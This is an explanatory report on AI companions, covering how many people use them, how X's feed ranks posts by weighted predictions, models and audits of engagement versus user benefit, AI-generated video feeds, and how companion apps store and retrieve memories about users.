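# AI companions and personalised social products: how personalisation, engagement and user input interact, and where their limits lie

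## What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot used for company, emotional support, romance or role-play. The user types or speaks to it, and it answers like a friend, a partner, a mentor or a fictional character. The user often picks its name and personality. Some companies sell chatbots made for this purpose, but many people use a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, in the same way.

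Researchers disagree on whether to define AI companions by their design or their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, defines them by design, as chatbots built to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate social role. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define companionship by use, as any social or emotionally engaged chat in which the user sees the chatbot as a personal, humanlike partner. They concede that the word "companionship" may suggest more mutual feeling than there is. Use is probably the better guide, because the products are becoming more alike. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software, so the main difference is the companion's relational purpose and the settings that serve it.

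### Dedicated apps, social platforms and general assistants

Replika, Character.AI and Chai are dedicated companion apps, which *What Parents Can See* (2026) defines as platforms whose main purpose is companionship or social, emotional or sexual chat. Replika's app-store page advertises a "romantic partner or mentor", according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five such apps. On Character.AI, users browse characters that other users have written, including romantic partners, therapists and figures from fiction, or write their own by giving a name, a personality and some guidelines for behaviour.

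Social platforms also offer AI companions. Meta has AI characters, Snapchat has My AI, and xAI offers an animated character called Ani through Grok, the chatbot on X. People come across these companions in apps they already use for other reasons.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini may well account for most companion use. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed survey answers from 467 British and American adults who said they talk to text-based AI for social purposes. When asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose assistant, 19.7% a dedicated app and 5.4% a chatbot inside a social platform. They spent an average of about five and a half hours a week on these conversations, though the time varied greatly. Because the sample contains only social users, it can't be used to estimate how common such use is. Practical motives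 and a feeling of companionship tended to occur together, so dividing users into those who want a tool and those who want a friend would misdescribe many of them.

Romance is a substantial part of AI companion use, but a smaller one than the publicity suggests. Romantic and sexual sites drew 44% of British visits to AI companion websites and 30% of visits worldwide, according to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025). Visitors to these sites spent less time per session and returned less often than visitors to sites that mix romance with coaching and personal support.

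### How the chatbots work and how companies measure use

An AI companion runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies train the model further so that the text it produces reads as a reply. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. In a companion app, the prompt usually contains the company's instructions, a description of the character, and the conversation so far, including the user's latest message.

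The model does not change from one message to the next, so the app has to supply all of this text for every reply. The context window is the text a model can read when it writes its next reply, and it has a maximum length. Anything outside it has no effect on the reply. If a companion mentions a birthday that came up months ago, other software probably stored the fact and put it back into the prompt.

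Companies judge these products largely by engagement, meaning how many days people use them, how many messages they send and how much time they spend. Retention is the share of users who are still active a given number of days after they start. If 1,000 people install an app on a Monday and 150 of them open it the following Monday, its seven-day retention is 15%.

A company can run an A/B test to find out whether a change raises either number, giving random groups of users different versions of the product and comparing what they do. Facebook has run such a test by withholding ads from a small group of users, who spent 7% more time on the platform, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). A test like this can show that people stayed longer, but the company needs another measure to tell whether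 they were glad they did.

### From friends' posts to AI partners

Facebook and Instagram once showed people mostly their friends' posts. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged this shift in court that April, as Kantrowitz reported in *Why AI is the New Social Media* (2025). Meta had a reason to stress these numbers because the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, had accused it of monopolising a market for keeping up with friends. If friends' posts matter less, it is more plausible that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. But the figures came from Meta's internal usage data, and the judge relied on them in ruling for the company.

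The court traced the change to several causes that reinforced one another. Smartphones made group chats easy, so people shared their news there instead of posting it to hundreds of acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Users' friend lists filled up with people they no longer knew well. Recommendation software became good enough to search millions of strangers' videos and find one that a user would rather watch than an old classmate's update. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, built its main feed on such recommendations, and Meta responded with its own short videos, called Reels. As people posted less publicly, Meta also had less to show. It warned in an internal document, "We are running out of [friends and family] inventory to show our users."

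Recommendation feeds, which replaced friends' posts, rank posts for each user by predicted response. However good the ranking, a feed can only choose from posts that already exist. AI-generated video loosens that limit because new material costs little to make. An AI companion goes further by writing each reply for one person, based on what that person has told it.

Kantrowitz argues that chatbots are filling a void left by friends' posts, and cites a *Harvard Business Review* report that ranked "companionship and therapy" as the top use of generative AI. The timing fits, but according to the court, much of the contact between friends moved into private messages. Companionship also looks far from dominant in at least one company's data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were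 "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. A small share of conversations can still involve many people.

AI companions matter whether or not they are replacing anything, because they combine features that earlier media had only in part. A novelist writes for many readers at once, and a feed learns from clicks and viewing time but does not compose a reply. A companion can write for one person, learns from what that person says, and is rewarded for holding their attention. The effects of this combination depend partly on how far the process can go. The technical ceiling is the point past which a product's design yields no further gain in fit or engagement.

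### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from under 2% of a population to more than 70%. Differences between the populations explain some of the gap, but the wording of the question probably explains more.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a census-matched survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, carried out before a trial began. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The survey also found that 5% used AI designed for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose AI. These last two figures seem to be shares of the people who had sought company or support from AI, not of all adults, because 68% is larger than 33%. If so, less than 2% of adults used dedicated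 products.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a much higher figure for companions in particular. In a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, about 20% said they had interacted with a chatbot in the form of an AI companion. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, while 44% did so at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample. Even 9% may be too high, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot before, compared with 58% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Matching a sample to the population by age, gender and region does not correct for unusual interest in technology. The sample of Kirk and colleagues may lean the same way, since its members were willing to spend a month talking to an AI.

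*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites nationally representative surveys of US adults in which 16% had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a figure of 70.5% from a 2025 global survey about using AI for emotional support. That is far higher than any figure from the British or American surveys.

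Surveys of young Americans show most clearly how question wording affects the results. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) asked teenagers about AI companions on behalf of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families and recommends that nobody under 18 use these products. The Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, asked another sample about chatbots in general. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports which chatbots the teenagers used, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what they used them for. The most recent figures are in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which includes children as young as nine.

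| Source | Sample | What the question covered | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% (37% of AI users) |
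| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | Same | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | Same | Ever used Character.AI | 9% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Would turn to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems | 5% |

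The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of AI companions. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but added that ChatGPT or Claude could qualify when someone used them as companions. A teenager who once chatted with ChatGPT about a television series could reasonably have answered yes. The definition excluded homework helpers, but 46% of the teenagers still said that they used or viewed companions as a tool or program, compared with 33% who reported any social use.

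The two surveys do agree on how many teenagers use companions for emotional or mental health support. Robb and Mann found that 12% said they did, and McClain and colleagues found the same share a few months later with similar wording. The surveys therefore seem to describe similar groups of teenagers. The 72% figure is a fair estimate of how many have tried something they would call a companion, but not of how many rely on one.

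Other question wordings inflate the numbers in different ways. In one survey of US teenagers, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year, so a single user could lead a whole group of friends to answer yes. Robb and Mann's report also has a headline that a third of users "choose AI companions over humans for serious conversations", but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Companion Piece* that the question asked whether a teenager had done this even once.

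Even within a single app, the number of companion users depends on how companionship is defined. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. This last measure is the broadest, because a single conversation is enough to qualify and romantic role-play can count even when the user treats it as fiction. People who share their chats may also differ from those who do not. The 11.8% figure is too narrow because it leaves out everyone who came for entertainment and grew attached later.

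Companies' user totals are a limited guide to how many people use AI companions. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, but that total may include people who no longer talk to the app. Counting only dedicated apps could also miss many people who use general chatbots for companionship. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in the same year, and if one in a hundred of them used it for companionship, that would be more than eight million people a week.

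The clearest predictors of using AI for companionship are youth and heavy use of AI in general. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, the odds of having used AI for company or support fell by about 2% with each year of age, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have done so. Enock and Margetts found that people with more education used chatbots more for practical tasks but not for social ones. American teenagers in households with incomes under $75,000 are twice as likely to use Character.AI as those in richer households (14% against 7%).

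Isolation also plays some part. Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. But most users do not give loneliness as their reason. Only 6% of the teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's survey said using one helped them feel less lonely, while 30% said it was entertaining and 28% said they were curious about the technology.

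## How social media feeds choose what to show

When someone opens a recommendation feed, software gathers posts they might see, predicts how they will respond to each one, turns the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The person's next actions become data for the following round. Companies rarely publish the details, but X (formerly Twitter) has released much of the code behind its main feed, For You. A release on 15 May 2026 described each stage, and another on 13 August added the weights that set how much each response counts.

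### From thousands of posts to one screen

The software first collects candidates, meaning posts that could go into the feed. As X (2026) describes its system, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another, Phoenix, searches posts from other accounts. Phoenix represents the user's history as one list of numbers and each post as another. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked.

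For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions, such as liking it, replying, or reporting it to X. It bases these estimates on the user's past behaviour, not on engineers' rules about what makes a post relevant. The August code makes about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the release. One prediction is how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

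The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight × prediction for action 1) + (weight × prediction for action 2) + …

In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) reported weights from the August code. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a new follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the post's link to share it elsewhere 20. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

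The weights apply to the probability that one viewer will act, not to a count of what other people have done. Some users missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report is 234 and the weight for a like is 0.5. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. A viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so without a large weight, reports would hardly affect the score.

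### Scoring three posts

Suppose the software is ranking three posts for one user. Post A is a holiday photo from an account she follows, post B is a political provocation from a stranger, and post C is a stranger's guide to fixing a bicycle. The weights below come from the August code, but the predictions are invented, and the example uses only five of the sixty or so. Each cell gives the prediction and the points it adds.

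| Predicted response | Weight | A: holiday photo | B: provocation | C: bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 | 10% → 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% → 0.100 | 8% → 0.400 | 1% → 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% → 0.020 | 0.2% → 0.040 | 1% → 0.200 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 5 s → 0.020 | 20 s → 0.080 | 30 s → 0.120 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.02% → −0.047 | 0.001% → −0.002 |
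| Sum | | 0.238 | 0.493 | 0.418 |
| Multiplier (0.75 for accounts she does not follow) | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Final score** | | **0.238** | **0.370** | **0.313** |

The provocation ranks first, although it is the post she is least likely to like and most likely to report. Its lead comes entirely from the reply prediction, and without that row it would rank last. The software has no separate entries for angry and friendly replies.

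Changing one weight can move a post from last place to first. If she and the author of the photo follow each other, the August code adds 15 to the reply weight for that post. The reply row for A then contributes 0.400 instead of 0.100, which raises A's score to 0.538 and puts it first.

After adding up each post's score, X makes further adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps about 44%, which stops one busy account from filling the screen. X can also move one post from a little-known author up to about fifteenth place, and it spreads out similar posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software picks 50 posts, runs safety checks and shows 35.

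Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history that Phoenix uses for its later predictions. If she replies to the provocative post, similar posts will probably score higher for her tomorrow. X also trains the model on records of behaviour, and the August release includes the training code.

Outsiders still can't check the whole system. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X's published code was "redacted" and did not allow real auditing (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release did supply the weights, but it contained synthetic data instead of users' records, so nobody outside the company can use it to rerun a real person's feed.

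Other platforms have used the same basic method. Meta says Facebook gathers the available posts and uses thousands of signals to predict which ones will interest a user. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives a simplified version of TikTok's formula, which adds up weighted predictions of likes, comments, plays and playing time. The weights differ between companies and over time. In Twitter's 2023 code, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In X's August 2026 code, a reply counted as much as 10 likes.

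### What a feed cannot supply or observe

A feed chooses from posts that already exist. This hardly matters for popular subjects such as football or cooking, which have more videos than anyone could watch. It matters more for unusual interests, and most of all for anything about the user's own life. If nobody has posted a guide to the user's particular bicycle, the feed can at best show a guide to a similar one.

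The software also records what a person tapped and how long they watched, but not why. Someone may watch a video for 30 seconds because it is useful or upsetting, or because they are waiting for a promised ending that never comes. Users can tap "not interested", but few do so often. Companies rely on behavioural data because it is plentiful and costs almost nothing to collect.

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. A shopkeeper can reasonably conclude that a customer who keeps buying the same bread likes it. The inference is weaker when people do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants a refill, but the guest may be hoping that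 someone will take the bowl away.

### When longer sessions make users worse off

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a mathematical model. They assume the platform tries to make its users happy and measures their happiness by session length. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the platform misreading its users' behaviour, not from greed.

In the paper's model, each user has two selves. The reflective self ("system 2") cares about whether the time was well spent, and its preferences count as the person's real ones. The impulsive self ("system 1") reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to open the app, correctly anticipating how the impulsive self will behave.

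Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", the quality that makes people reach for another chip.

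A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these brings no benefit and costs *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

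expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose a platform makes its content more moreish without making it better. As an invented example, let *W* be 1, *v* be 1.5 and *q* be 0.9. When *p* is zero, the user views 10 items on average and gains 5 units of benefit. When *p* is 0.5, she views 11 items and gains 4 units, and when it is 0.8, she views 14 and gains 1. When *p* reaches five-sixths, she views 15 items and gains nothing. If *p* rises any further, she stops using the app.

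Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only moreishness changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero net benefit. As moreishness rose, a company tracking session length would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Better content also makes sessions longer, so session length alone can't distinguish higher quality from higher moreishness.

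In the model, moreishness can benefit the user, because items that appeal to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable to the reflective one. Suppose *v* in the example rises by 0.4 × *p*. The user's benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from zero to 0.5, and falls after that. The longest sessions come at a *p* of about 0.9, when she views between 18 and 19 items and again gains nothing. Some increase in engagement therefore helps her, but a company that keeps maximising it will raise *p* past the point where she benefits most.

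Retention would not give much warning either. A user in this model keeps returning as long as a visit has any value to her, so she appears loyal until she leaves. Real users would leave at different times, so the decline would be more gradual.

In the model, every item comes from the same distribution, and the feed does not adapt during a session. The model also omits habit formation, in which past use changes how much a person wants the next session. People probably foresee their own behaviour less accurately than the model assumes. Someone who expects to spend five minutes on an app and spends an hour could keep returning even though it makes them worse off. Engagement would then be an even poorer guide to whether an app benefits its users than the model implies.

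### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted

Twitter offered an unusual chance to test engagement ranking because users could choose between its ranked timeline and a chronological one containing only accounts they followed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two timelines for 806 American users in February 2023.

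Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline and hid them from view while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and rated what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to the other side.

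The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much a rating varied within the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
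| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |

Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen, even though Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

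Readers reported more happiness with the ranked timeline, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three, since a platform has reason to make people want to return. The ranking seems to have favoured strong feeling in general, not only outrage.

The main comparison is fairly convincing because each person rated tweets from both timelines without knowing which timeline each tweet came from, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. When GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets in place of the readers, the results were in the same direction. But the participants were paid online workers who used Twitter in a desktop browser, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling. The audit also measured reactions to a few tweets, not lasting changes in anyone's politics or mood.

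A later study suggests how replies may contribute to the problem. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 715 American X users completed a questionnaire about their values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and shared their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, while those the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts that went against their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn heavily from those replies.

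The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave a similar explanation. Bier told users that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that angry replies had caused people to see more of it. X then raised the weight on replies to friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This change moved the holiday photo to first place in the example above.

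A platform could instead ask people what they want to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives to particular values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. Milli and colleagues built each participant a timeline from the tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's existing views. Stated preferences correct some of the errors in behavioural data, but a feed that follows them closely could become an echo chamber.

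### AI-generated feeds

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of AI-generated video. Meta put its feed, Vibes, inside its Meta AI app, and OpenAI released a separate app called Sora. In both, users could type a description to generate a short video and share it with other people.

Sora's monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and had fallen to about 1.1 million by February 2026. On 24 March, about six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

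Weak retention is one likely cause of the two-thirds drop in Sora's downloads over three months. Downloads count new users, so they don't measure retention directly, and they can also fall because everyone interested already has the app. That seems unlikely here, because OpenAI could advertise Sora through ChatGPT to far more people than ever installed it. Such a steep drop looks more like fading novelty. People who keep using a social app also tend to bring in their friends, and there is little sign of that in Sora's numbers.

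OpenAI was also short of computing power. Generating video takes far more computation than generating text, and every clip used chips that could have served ChatGPT or trained new models. TikTok doesn't need computing power to generate videos, because its users film them.

The two causes probably worked together. A company might leave a modestly popular app running if it were cheap, but OpenAI was too short of chips to do so, and weak demand made Sora the product to cut. If users had come back every day, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to find the chips or to sell enough advertising to pay for them.

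The success of Vibes is harder to judge because it launched inside a general AI app, whose downloads include both people who came for the videos and people who wanted an assistant. Its survival would also be weak evidence of popularity, since Meta tries many products at once. In December 2026 it announced its twelfth new app of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*). A few weeks after Vibes launched, Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. Sora's closure suggests that it could not for OpenAI, at least at 2025 costs, but Meta has more money and a huge existing audience.

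### Watching, making and talking

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, says that most users of such products consume content and few create it. If so, making video easier to produce directly helps only a minority. Everyone else will judge an AI-generated feed by whether its next video is better than TikTok's. TikTok already has more videos than anyone could watch, so an unlimited supply of AI-generated ones adds little for these viewers unless the new videos are better or suit them more closely.

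On Sora and Vibes, somebody wrote a prompt and the feed showed the resulting video to many people, much like a filmed one. This did not solve the problem of matching videos to individual viewers. A feed could instead generate a separate video for each viewer without waiting for a prompt, but that would be expensive because the company could no longer spread the cost of one clip over thousands of views. The company would also still have to guess what each viewer wanted from taps and viewing time.

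People may create more as better tools make it easier. Sora offers some support for this, since millions of people installed an app in which making videos was a main attraction. But its decline suggests that an easy tool is not enough to keep them making things month after month.

Using an AI companion involves both consuming and creating. Users have to write, which takes more effort than scrolling, and Thompson's point implies that this will put many people off. But they only have to answer a message, which is easier than thinking of an idea for a video or facing an audience, and their replies give the companion information that a feed could only infer. Text also costs much less to produce than video, although a companion can't reuse one person's replies for others.

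| | Recommendation feed | AI-generated feed | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of content | Posts that people have made | Videos generated from users' prompts | Replies generated for one user |
| Signals used | Mostly taps, replies and viewing time | The same, plus prompts from those who create | The user's messages, character settings and stored facts about them |
| Effort asked of the user | Very little | Very little to watch, some to create | Regular writing or speaking |
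| Cost per minute to the company | Very low | High for each new video, lower when many people watch it | Moderate for text, higher for voice or video, and not shared between users |

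## How a companion remembers and adapts to one person

The language model behind a companion stores nothing between messages. The app therefore has to save what matters, find it when it becomes relevant and put it into the context window, and each of these steps can go wrong.

### One user, two conversations

Suppose a user named Ruth talks to a companion named Sam on a Tuesday evening. She is dreading a job interview on Friday because she froze at her last one when the panel asked about the two years she spent caring for her father. She jokes that she will become a shepherd if Friday goes badly. Her sister Nell is staying until Sunday, and Ruth has given up coffee.

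Each time Ruth sends a message, the app assembles a prompt from several parts:

1. the company's instructions and the description of Sam's character
2. a profile of Ruth, if the app keeps one
3. stored memories that seem relevant to her message
4. the most recent part of the conversation, ending with the message itself

Commercial character software works in roughly this way, according to Convai's *Long Term Memory*, a technical overview from a maker of talking game characters.

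The parts must all fit in the context window, whose size companies measure in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. If Sam's window holds 8,000 tokens and the first three parts take up 2,000, there is room for about 4,500 words of conversation. Once Ruth and Sam have written more than that, the app has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary.

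During or after the conversation, the app also extracts facts to keep. It can do this by sending the text to a language model with instructions to list anything new about the user.

Three weeks later Ruth writes, "I didn't get the job, and I can't face another interview." The app starts a new conversation and searches its notes for anything relevant. Apps commonly do this by comparing a list of numbers that represents the message with a list that represents each note, much as X does to find candidate posts.

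| What Ruth said on Tuesday | What the app stored | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| She has an interview on Friday | "Ruth has a job interview" | Kept, and useful |
| She froze when a panel asked about her years as a carer | Nothing | Lost |
| Nell is staying until Sunday | "Ruth's sister Nell is staying with her" | Out of date |
| She will become a shepherd | "Ruth wants to become a shepherd" | Wrong, because it was a joke |
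| She has given up coffee | "Ruth doesn't drink coffee" | Kept, but irrelevant to this message |

With these notes in the prompt, the model might commiserate about the interview, suggest a quiet evening with Nell and ask about the sheep. It can't help Ruth prepare for the question she fears most, because the app never stored it.

### From longer context to personal models

The simplest remedy is a longer context window, which lets the model read more of the original conversation. Some companies sell this as an upgrade. Storychat, a character-chat app, gives free users an 8K window and its top subscribers 64K, and lets users raise the limit to 1M. A longer context uses up their allowance faster because the model has to process more text for every reply.

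Apps can also store old conversations and search them later, or condense them into summaries. ChatGPT has drawn on past chats since April 2025. According to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Anthropic gave all Claude users a memory in March 2026 that keeps a running summary instead of full conversations. A transcript would have preserved Ruth's story about the panel, though the app would still have had to find it. A summary is shorter and easier to use, but writing one requires guessing what will matter later.

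Extracted facts, like the notes about Ruth, are shorter still. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, usually saved a fact only on a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Replika shows users a list of stored memories. According to Blockchain News, Character.AI added a feature in 2026 that automatically collects facts about characters and their relationships, and another that lets users pin important messages. Paying subscribers get twice as many pins.

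An inferred profile goes beyond what the user has asked the app to save. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of facts with a profile based on many conversations and written by a background process the company calls "dreaming". The profile is in prose, with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The process also updates entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Such an update would have corrected the note about Nell.

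Replika describes a similar hidden layer that draws on patterns in the user's whole conversation history. Some systems compress such patterns into a string of numbers instead of sentences. Even the developers may then struggle to tell which traits the profile contains, as Sampson and Bogen (2025) explain in *It's (Getting) Personal*.

All these methods change the text that goes into a shared model. A company could instead give each user a separate model by training it further on that person's conversations. Sampson and Bogen called this "conceivable" in 2025 and said that companies mostly used such training to suit a type of user or a field of work. OpenAI's 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory describes remembered context, not a separate model for each user. Separate models would be expensive to store and run.

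Researchers have found a cheaper way to fit a system to one person, using a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. A method called PReF learns several scoring functions from many people's preferences and combines them differently for each user:

score for Ruth = (her weight 1 × score 1) + (her weight 2 × score 2) + …

The scoring functions are the same for everyone, so the system only has to learn Ruth's weights. PReF needed five pieces of feedback per user, and its replies won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, according to *What is Personalization?*, a summary of personalisation research. Another method, CoPL, estimates a user's missing preferences from those of similar users and needs as few as eight ratings from each person. Neither method seems to have been used in a companion product.

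It's unclear how much personalisation methods would add to a companion. In an experiment on political and other persuasion that thezvi discusses, personalising a chatbot through prompts, further training or a reward model made it less than one percentage point more persuasive. He suspects the techniques are still immature. The result also may not apply to companions, because persuading someone is a different task from keeping them company.

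### How well memory works

ChatGPT's memory has improved quickly, at least by OpenAI's own tests. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT correctly used facts from earlier chats in 41.5% of test cases with its 2024 memory, 67.9% with the 2025 version and 82.8% with the 2026 one. The 2026 system followed users' preferences in 71.3% of cases and gave answers that were right for the current date in 75.1%, so it still gets questions whose answers change with time, like the one about Nell, wrong about one time in four.

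Public benchmarks let researchers compare methods. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LongMemEval and LoCoMo as the two most widely used. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories. Some require a single fact, while others require the system to combine several conversations, use a corrected fact instead of the old one, or work out when something happened. For questions whose answer the user never gave, the system should say that it doesn't know. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about conversations between two people over many sessions.

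*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the LongMemEval and BEAM benchmarks to test whether elaborate memory systems do better than a simple search of the original messages. The six systems tested turn conversations into facts, summaries or linked notes.

| What the model received | Accuracy on LongMemEval | Accuracy on BEAM |
|---|---|---|
| The history itself, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2% | 24.4% |
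| Original messages found by the best search | 78.0% | 56.2% |
| Notes from the best of the six memory systems | 64.0% | 53.9% |
| Notes from the worst of the six | 46.4% | 29.0% |

Simple search beat the memory systems on both benchmarks, although some of them took hours to process a single conversation. With a weaker search method, however, accuracy on LongMemEval fell from 78.0% to 63.2%, slightly below that of the best memory system. A company that compared its new memory system only with the weaker search could easily conclude that it had made progress.

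Zhou and colleagues also bypassed the search step to find out where the memory systems failed. Some had lost the necessary information when they wrote their notes, as Sam's app did with Ruth's story about the panel. Others had kept it but couldn't find it.

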